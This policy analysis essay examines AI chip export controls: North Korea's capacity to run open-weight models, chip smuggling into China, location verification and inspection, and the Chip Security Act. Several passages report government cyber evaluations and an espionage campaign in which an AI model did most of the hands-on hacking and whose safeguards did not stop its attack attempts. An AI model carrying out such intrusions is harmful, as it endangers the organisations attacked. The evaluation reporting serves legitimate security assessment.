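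The comparison doesn't hold for manufacturing, because North Korea can build centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but not advanced chips. Around 2000, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan supplied it with about two dozen centrifuges, and its engineers learned from these samples and built thousands. To copy an H100 AI chip, they would need chipmaking machines that even China struggles to replace. KDI (2026), a South Korean state research institute, finds that North Korea's machine industry still has a gap between building individual pieces of equipment and using them in mass production. North Korea must therefore import every advanced chip, so a ban that limits those imports also limits how much AI it can run.

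Chips also lose their usefulness faster than a warhead, which can deter an invasion for decades if engineers maintain it. A stock of chips wears out, and it gives less of an advantage each year as other countries install better ones. A state that wants to keep up has to go on smuggling, and every new shipment gives investigators another chance to catch it.

In other ways chips are harder to deny than nuclear equipment. Few people have an innocent reason to buy centrifuge parts, whereas gamers and businesses buy millions of graphics cards and resell them when they upgrade. Satellite images can reveal an enrichment plant under construction, but a few servers could be in the basement of any university. An engineer with suitable hardware can also download a capable AI model for free, whereas enriched uranium has to be produced or physically obtained.

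The politics are also less favourable than in 2017, when China and Russia supported sanctions because they too objected to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests. There has never been similar agreement about the country's use of AI. In June 2024 Russia signed a treaty with North Korea that, according to Yoon, encourages joint AI research, and the two governments held an information technology exhibition in North Korea that October.

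## How little hardware is enough

North Korea could smuggle in a few dozen AI chips much more easily than several thousand, so the effect of a ban depends on what a state can do with each quantity. A state needs few chips to run a model that someone else has trained. Training a new one takes far more, though the number falls every year as methods improve.

### Running a downloaded model

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one of the strongest open-weight models. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights.

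To run the model at full speed, the chips must hold all of those weights in memory. Weights stored at lower precision take up less memory. K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and published it that way. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the published files at 1.56 terabytes.

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1.13 terabytes of memory, or 141 gigabytes per chip. That is too little for Kimi K3, but two servers can hold the whole model and leave about 700 gigabytes for the conversations it is processing. An 8-bit version would need three servers. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page of settings for a program that many companies use to run models, lists two such servers as a verified setup. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips only because larger groups run the model more efficiently,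 so a state that just wants a working copy can use fewer.

Two servers can run K3 for roughly a hundred people or AI agents at once. K3 uses only a few of its many specialised parts at a time, so only 104 billion of its weights are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each active weight takes about two operations, so a token takes roughly 208 billion. The servers' sixteen H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, have a combined peak of about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second. If they reach only 5 percent of that, they produce about 3,800 tokens a second, or about 40 a second for each user.

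A patient user may not need AI chips. An ordinary server with 2 terabytes of memory can also hold K3. For each token, the server has to read the active weights, which are about 52 gigabytes. If its memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second, it can write at most about 10 tokens a second, which is about as fast as most people read. The UN ban on North Korea covers this server too, but a customs officer would see no sign that it was meant for AI.

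### What Kimi K3 can do

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability soon after its launch. They published the results on 23 July 2026 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

In one test, the model had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The other test was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers compared K3 with the strongest American closed models and with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then.

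| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | No figure | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

K3 is clearly behind in hacking, especially at the hardest part of the browser test. But it did complete the whole network attack once without human help, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, so by the estimate above, two servers could make ten attempts of this length in about three days. The slow server without AI chips would need almost four months for one attempt.

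The results are less informative about attacks on real targets. The testers gave the models access to the network at the start and built in a path to the end. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to see what they could do at full strength, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table indicates.

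A model this far behind can still be useful to a state's hackers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of attacking about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 gets about as far in the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the campaign was detected. So an open-weight model that North Korea could run domestically is probably at least as good at hacking as the model the Chinese group used.

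UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a state has a few servers of its own, denying it access to hosted models can delay its AI hacking capabilities by roughly that long. The institute warned that the next gap might be wider because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and K3's results suggest that open-weight models had not caught up by July.

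The gap is smaller in ordinary programming. In Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, K3 scores 67.5 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 70 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 73 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot chose which tests to report, and it admits that users will still notice a difference. But K3 could probably replace most of what North Korea's IT workers now get from Claude, because they mostly build websites and apps.

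If Beijing banned Chinese companies from publishing weights tomorrow, North Korea would miss the next model but could keep using K3. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that even a developer that deleted a dangerous model might not be able to prove to other countries that no copies survived.

### Training a model from scratch

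A state with access to good open-weight models has little reason to train its own, because it can adapt an existing one with far less compute. Training from scratch would matter if developers stopped publishing strong models, or if the state wanted a capability that no published model had.

The number of operations available for training is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a state has 1,000 H100s and runs them at 40 percent utilisation for a year:

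1,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.25×10²⁵ operations

That is slightly more than CSIS's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 40 percent is optimistic for a new team, since keeping a thousand chips busy on one job takes skill.

The best models of 2026 used more compute, but less than many outsiders had thought. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released this year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. At 1.25×10²⁵ operations a year, the thousand H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. A state would need about 32,000 H100s to do it in three months.

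backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for proposed treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guessed 3×10²⁶ for Fable 5, which would take the thousand chips 24 years. But he also thought that methods found since then had already cut the requirement to about a third of that.

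### Better methods shrink the job

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

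where ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same gain from compute alone would have to multiply its operations by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six. So the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

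The true rate could be very different. Ho and colleagues had only three of Meta's model families to estimate k from, and the uncertainty runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year. One family, Llama 3.1, suggested about twentyfold. Earlier research cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the gain at about threefold. Here is how long a thousand H100s would take to train a model that needs 10²⁶ operations with today's methods:

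| Yearly gain in efficiency | With today's methods | With one more year's gains | With two more years' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 years | 2 years 8 months | 11 months |
| 6 times | 8 years | 16 months | Under 3 months |
| 20 times | 8 years | 5 months | 1 week |

A state in this position would finish sooner if it waited before starting to train. With sixfold yearly gains, it could wait 18 months, train for about six and a half months, and have the model two years from now. With threefold gains, the fastest plan takes just under three years. A ban that held North Korea to a thousand H100s might therefore delay it by two or three years in training a model like today's, rather than the eight years it would take without these gains.

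All this assumes that the know-how reaches the target state, and some of it certainly will. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits a new design and better training data with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Anyone can read the report, and the published weights show the design in full. But making the design work on a thousand chips is harder than knowing it, and the report doesn't come with the training data.

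The leading American companies publish much less. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict text before their final stage of training. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If secret methods explain much of this, the leaders, but not outsiders, may be improving faster than the table assumes. But North Korea could steal some of these methods through its IT workers at foreign companies.

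The estimate also covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, and assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models. A state would also need good data, which Yoon listed among North Korea's main shortages. An open-weight model can help by writing training material on the state's own servers, where no foreign company can cut off access.

Better methods also help with inference. A smaller model that matches K3 would need less memory and less computation per token, so the same two servers could run more copies. A cap on chips therefore becomes less restrictive every year, even if no more chips get through.

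Barnett argues that if this continued until one gaming card could train a dangerous model, governments would probably be unable to control AI through hardware. He thinks lasting restraint would require limits on research that makes AI more capable. Such limits would also keep a hardware ban effective for longer, but they would have to apply to the countries imposing the ban as well as to its target.

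How much this erosion matters depends on why outsiders want the ban. If they mainly want to stay ahead, it may not matter much, because the same methods also make their own, much larger stocks of chips more productive. It matters more if they want to prevent the use of AI to design weapons, because the amount of help someone needs to design a weapon doesn't rise when other countries' models improve.

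### Money, power and weight

Indosat paid about $43,000 per Blackwell chip for its racks. The table below assumes $40,000 for each H100 or H200, including its share of the server, and triples that to allow for smuggling. It also assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

| Task | Chips | Normal price | Triple price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 16 | $640,000 | $1.9 million | 24 kilowatts |
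| Run Kimi K3 on the smallest group of chips Moonshot recommends | 64 | $2.6 million | $7.7 million | 96 kilowatts |
| Do 10²⁶ operations in eight years | 1,000 | $40 million | $120 million | 1.5 megawatts |
| Do 10²⁶ operations in three months | 32,000 | $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion | 48 megawatts |

North Korea stole an average of about $6 million a day in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of 2025. Even if it paid triple the normal price for hardware, eight hours of theft at that rate would pay for two servers, and 20 days would pay for a thousand chips. The 32,000 chips would take 21 months at the same price, and the government could buy nothing else with the stolen money during that time.

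Electricity is scarce in North Korea, but a diesel generator could power two servers, and a small hydroelectric plant could power a thousand chips. A 48-megawatt site would need a substantial power station and a large cooling system, both of which satellites could spot.

A thousand H100s would come in 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, which two or three lorries could carry. Smugglers have already moved many times that number into China, so a Chinese broker with access to that supply could divert a thousand chips without anyone noticing. But a machine used for years of training will lose chips to breakdowns, and each replacement has to cross the border too.

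Foreign investigators would also struggle to notice a thousand chips missing from the world's total. According to the research group Epoch AI, the biggest AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to many other companies and governments.

### What a few servers can't do

A state with two servers has a strong model but can run only about a hundred conversations at once, which might be enough for a weapons laboratory or a team of hackers. An American company can easily run 10,000 K3 agents at once, each writing 40 tokens a second. On the same assumptions, a state would need about 1,700 chips to do this.

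How much computing a model can use also affects what it can do. UK AISI reports that no model it tested could finish the simulated network attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A state with very few chips has to choose between one long attempt and many short ones, and its hackers must share the machines with other users. The army and the intelligence agencies would probably come first, leaving little for hospitals, factories or schools. Outsiders who mainly want to weaken North Korea's economy might count that shortage as success.

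Developing better models takes even more hardware. A developer tries out many ideas, most of which fail, before committing to one large run. This is partly why Kaplan, despite the modest size of Anthropic's training runs, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state with a thousand chips could copy what others had worked out, but it would have few to spare for new research. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that small and medium-sized countries in general can realistically run open-weight models on their own hardware but can't train new ones at the leaders' pace.

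Barnett argues that this limit may not last. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A model that could do AI research by itself might then find better training methods while running on those few chips, and a small state that had it would no longer have to wait for foreign know-how. The state would still need chips to test the model's ideas, though, and a developer with a hundred times as many could test ideas much faster.

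## Smuggling chips into China, and tracking them

A few dozen smuggled chips could help North Korea a great deal, but China's leading developers each need tens of thousands. Smugglers have supplied China on that scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached the country in breach of US controls by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, though the true number could easily be half or double the estimate.

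### What the United States banned

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to any buyer in China. The rule covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but had slower links, so they needed no licence.

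A second rule, in October 2023, dropped the test of link speed. It covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more for total processing performance, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. That ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, or 15 percent of an H100's score. Its memory is faster than an H100's, which makes it useful for inference. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

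In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but by then China had its own doubts about the chip and restricted imports. (Since December 2025 Washington has also licensed some sales of the stronger H200.)

Each new control gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. In late 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought smuggling was still fairly limited but would grow. By the spring of 2025, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. The most popular chip was the B200, which is about 15 times as powerful as the H20, the chip the US government had just stopped Nvidia from selling to China.

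### From the server maker to the buyer

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which build them into computers for data centres and cloud companies. Diversion usually starts after that. US prosecutors describe one route in their case against people at Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker:

1. A firm that the indictment calls Company-1 ordered servers from Super Micro, at the defendants' direction.
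2. Super Micro sold it the servers as if it were the final customer.
3. Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use so many machines. It passed most of them to brokers who worked closely with the defendants.
4. The brokers sent the servers to China.

Prosecutors value the servers that went to Company-1 at $2.5 billion. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages in the indictment imply that at least half of the total went there.

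Press reports say that a Bangkok company called OBON received about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. He says that in most of the known cases, a little-known company similarly ordered and received far more chips than it had any obvious use for. A seller could have spotted this without tracking technology by asking where the customer planned to run the servers.

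Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that are under US export controls, so traders inside China can advertise them openly. Some of the final sellers are companies you wouldn't expect to sell servers. Grunewald describes financing filings that show how one set of banned Nvidia servers changed hands inside China. An online alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold them to a drone distributor, which now rents them to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes this account.

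Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That makes Chinese AI more expensive, but a company the size of Alibaba can still afford it.

### The main cases

Much of the public evidence consists of accusations that no court has yet tested. These are four of the cases in Epoch AI's list:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | Legal status |
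|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 | US investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | The chief executive has pleaded not guilty in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |

The case that ended in a plea deal is by far the smallest of the four. One of the three men charged in the Super Micro case co-founded the company, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

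Megaspeed is harder to judge, because its main business was legal at the time. The Singapore company bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but couldn't find the other 50,000.

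Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had counted every one. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found on the later visits. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The missing chips may have been in warehouses all along. Without a published count, outsiders have to rely on Nvidia's own inspection of chips that it sold.

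Megaspeed's ownership has also attracted suspicion. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced a network of owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences if its ultimate parent were Chinese.

C4ADS also looked for smuggling in public records and found two smaller routes. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers lacked the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and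 mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

These amounts are tiny next to the Super Micro case. An average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of a single eight-chip server. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Shipments of this size add little to China's total compute, but two of them could give a military laboratory enough hardware to run a strong open-weight model.

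### How many chips got through?

Smuggled chips are diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the diversions and once from the sales.

The diversion estimate is based on allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding shipments known to have failed. The alleged shipments total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of the computing power.

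Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and for chips that might have left the supply chain without reaching China. It raised the total to account for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that about a quarter of diverted compute has been detected.

The estimate depends heavily on that last step, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro compute, half of the missing Megaspeed compute, and everything in the smaller cases reached China, for a total of about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's usual 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of the true total, smugglers moved about 600,000. Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew many random values for each uncertain number and got a median of about 530,000.

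Nobody knows the real detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the rates it uses for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expected a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier deals. Its 90 percent range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 10 percent would give a total of 1.5 million and a rate of 80 percent would give about 190,000. That range is nearly as wide as Epoch AI's diversion estimate of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

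The resale estimate starts with the number of sellers in China. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers operated that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that sellers handled about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to around 146,000 chips for 2024.

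For 2025, the resale estimate uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers, because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban, when one dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. The median for the two years combined is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, weighting the diversion estimate more heavily because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the resale figure because both estimates have a long tail of very high values that pulls the average up.

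Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent. But several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips reported by the Financial Times may include some of the Super Micro servers. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range suggests.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that figure as the starting point for a projection of 2025. The table gives medians with 90 percent ranges. (Medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly.)

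| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
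| H100-equivalents in both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates that only about 25% more chips were smuggled than ChinaTalk does, but almost 50% more computing power. This is because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried better chips, with fewer old A100s in 2024 and about as many Blackwells as older chips in 2025. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting both support that assumption.

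The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on the one CNAS used. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

More recent reporting suggests a single network may have moved a large share of the total. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion, according to Grunewald. That would be about half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate. It is unclear how many of them came from Megaspeed or when they all arrived, so the figure can't simply be added to those from other cases.

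### Nvidia's answer

For years Jensen Huang insisted there was no evidence of chip smuggling. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether such remarks had misled officials deciding on export licences. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that compliance was a top priority and that diverting its products was "a losing proposition", because it doesn't service or support smuggled systems. But the prices buyers in China pay for these systems suggest they can manage without that support.

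Congress took a much closer interest in November, after Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang resigned and then returned as chief executive. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on 1 December he answered questions from House lawmakers in private for more than 11 hours and acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

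He repeated the admission in public two days later, before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, among companies that weren't Nvidia's customers.

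*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren accusing Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Huang's defence is plausible for Super Micro's servers, because Nvidia sold the chips in them to an established American manufacturer. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, which Nvidia had approved as an official cloud partner. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. Those letters would be better evidence of what Nvidia knew than anything said at the hearing.

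### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

If Nvidia can't know who ends up with its chips, the chips themselves could at least reveal roughly where they are. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
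3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and stops the clock.
4. The length of the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

The formula is

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a message is sent must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the realistic limit is 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and both the chip and the network equipment take time to process the message.

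These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so the server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. This is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

How well it works depends on the distance to the border. The table gives the slowest reply that would still prove a chip is outside mainland China and Hainan:

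| Location of the trusted server | Approximate distance to the nearest part of China | Slowest reply that rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 5 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | Under 1 millisecond |

A data centre in Singapore or southern Malaysia could easily answer a server in Singapore in time. In Hanoi, ordinary processing delays might use up the whole millisecond, so an honest customer there could fail the test. This matters because Vietnam is on one of the routes that C4ADS found. Hong Kong, where many of those shipments went, is subject to the same US chip controls as the mainland, so the test doesn't need to distinguish a chip there from one in Shenzhen.

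The method fails if someone copies a chip's secret key, because another machine near the trusted server could then answer in the chip's place. Relaying the server's messages to the real chip in China wouldn't work, because the signal would still have to travel the whole distance. Chipmakers would have to protect the keys well enough that extracting them from thousands of chips would cost more than the chips are worth.

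A smuggler could also keep the chips offline. A missing reply doesn't reveal where a chip is, and an honest owner might disconnect one for repairs or keep it in a secure data centre with no outside connection. But if thousands of chips that a company bought last month stop replying, investigators know which company to visit. In the Super Micro case, they might have had that warning within weeks.

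Location checks can't identify the user either. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test while an engineer in Beijing rented it.

Nvidia already has software that could do part of this job. Huang told senators that its Fleet Intelligence system helps to identify chips and verify their location, though he conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. On 30 November the company said it would require the system for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This would cover companies like Megaspeed, but not necessarily a broker who buys servers from another manufacturer and never turns on the software.

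### Sending inspectors

An inspector can visit the data centre and compare the serial numbers on the machines with the seller's records. This needs no new technology and works for chips already abroad, but it takes staff and the operator's cooperation.

Inspectors could detect diversion on the scale that officials suspected at Megaspeed by checking a small random sample of servers. If its 136,000 chips came in servers of eight, there were 17,000 servers. If 37 percent of those were missing, as in Nvidia's first audit, an inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random from the sales records and asked to see those machines would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need about 300 checks for a 95 percent chance.

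Random checks would almost never detect the loss of two servers, which is all North Korea would need to run Kimi K3. Location checks are more likely to detect such a loss because they can test every chip every day.

Inspections also have to be a surprise, because an operator with enough warning could bring the machines back or borrow someone else's, though matching serial numbers would be hard. And the inspectors have to be looking for diversion. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff, who came to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

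The cheapest check is to have the buyer state in writing where the chips are. If the buyer lies, prosecutors can cite the statement later, but this is of little use against a front company that expects to disappear.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require some form of checking. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

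Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose location signals, regular inspections or another method. It would also have to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or whenever someone had tampered with it.

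Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require random ones. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. The original bill gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms. Under the March version, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. Her objection about inspections is more serious. The department can act before a deadline, but it might reasonably conclude that yearly visits with plenty of notice satisfy the bill.

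The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But the company's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account easier to believe.

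The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the task would cost the government only about $12 million through 2031, roughly what Indosat paid for 280 Blackwell chips. Most of the work would fall on companies, including sellers who lose business when they report a customer.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill, along with two others on chips and chipmaking machines, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

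Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defence bill would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

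If the bill becomes law this month and keeps the one-year deadline, companies may not have to start tracking chips until December 2027. The requirement in the March version applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it seems to exclude chips already abroad that stay where they are. It would not help recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that have already reached China.

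## China's ability to make its own AI chips

Tracking exported chips would not affect the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, about 41 percent of all AI chips delivered there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. To limit that supply, other countries have to withhold the machines that make chips and the parts that go into them.

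### The production chain

An AI chip goes through five main steps:

1. Design: engineers lay out billions of transistors, using specialised software that is mostly American.
2. Lithography: a machine projects the layout onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using light. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer details.
3. Fabrication: a factory repeats the lithography dozens of times, etching and adding material in between, and then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.
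4. Memory: another factory stacks memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor very quickly. It accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.
5. Packaging: a third factory joins the processor dies and the memory into one device.

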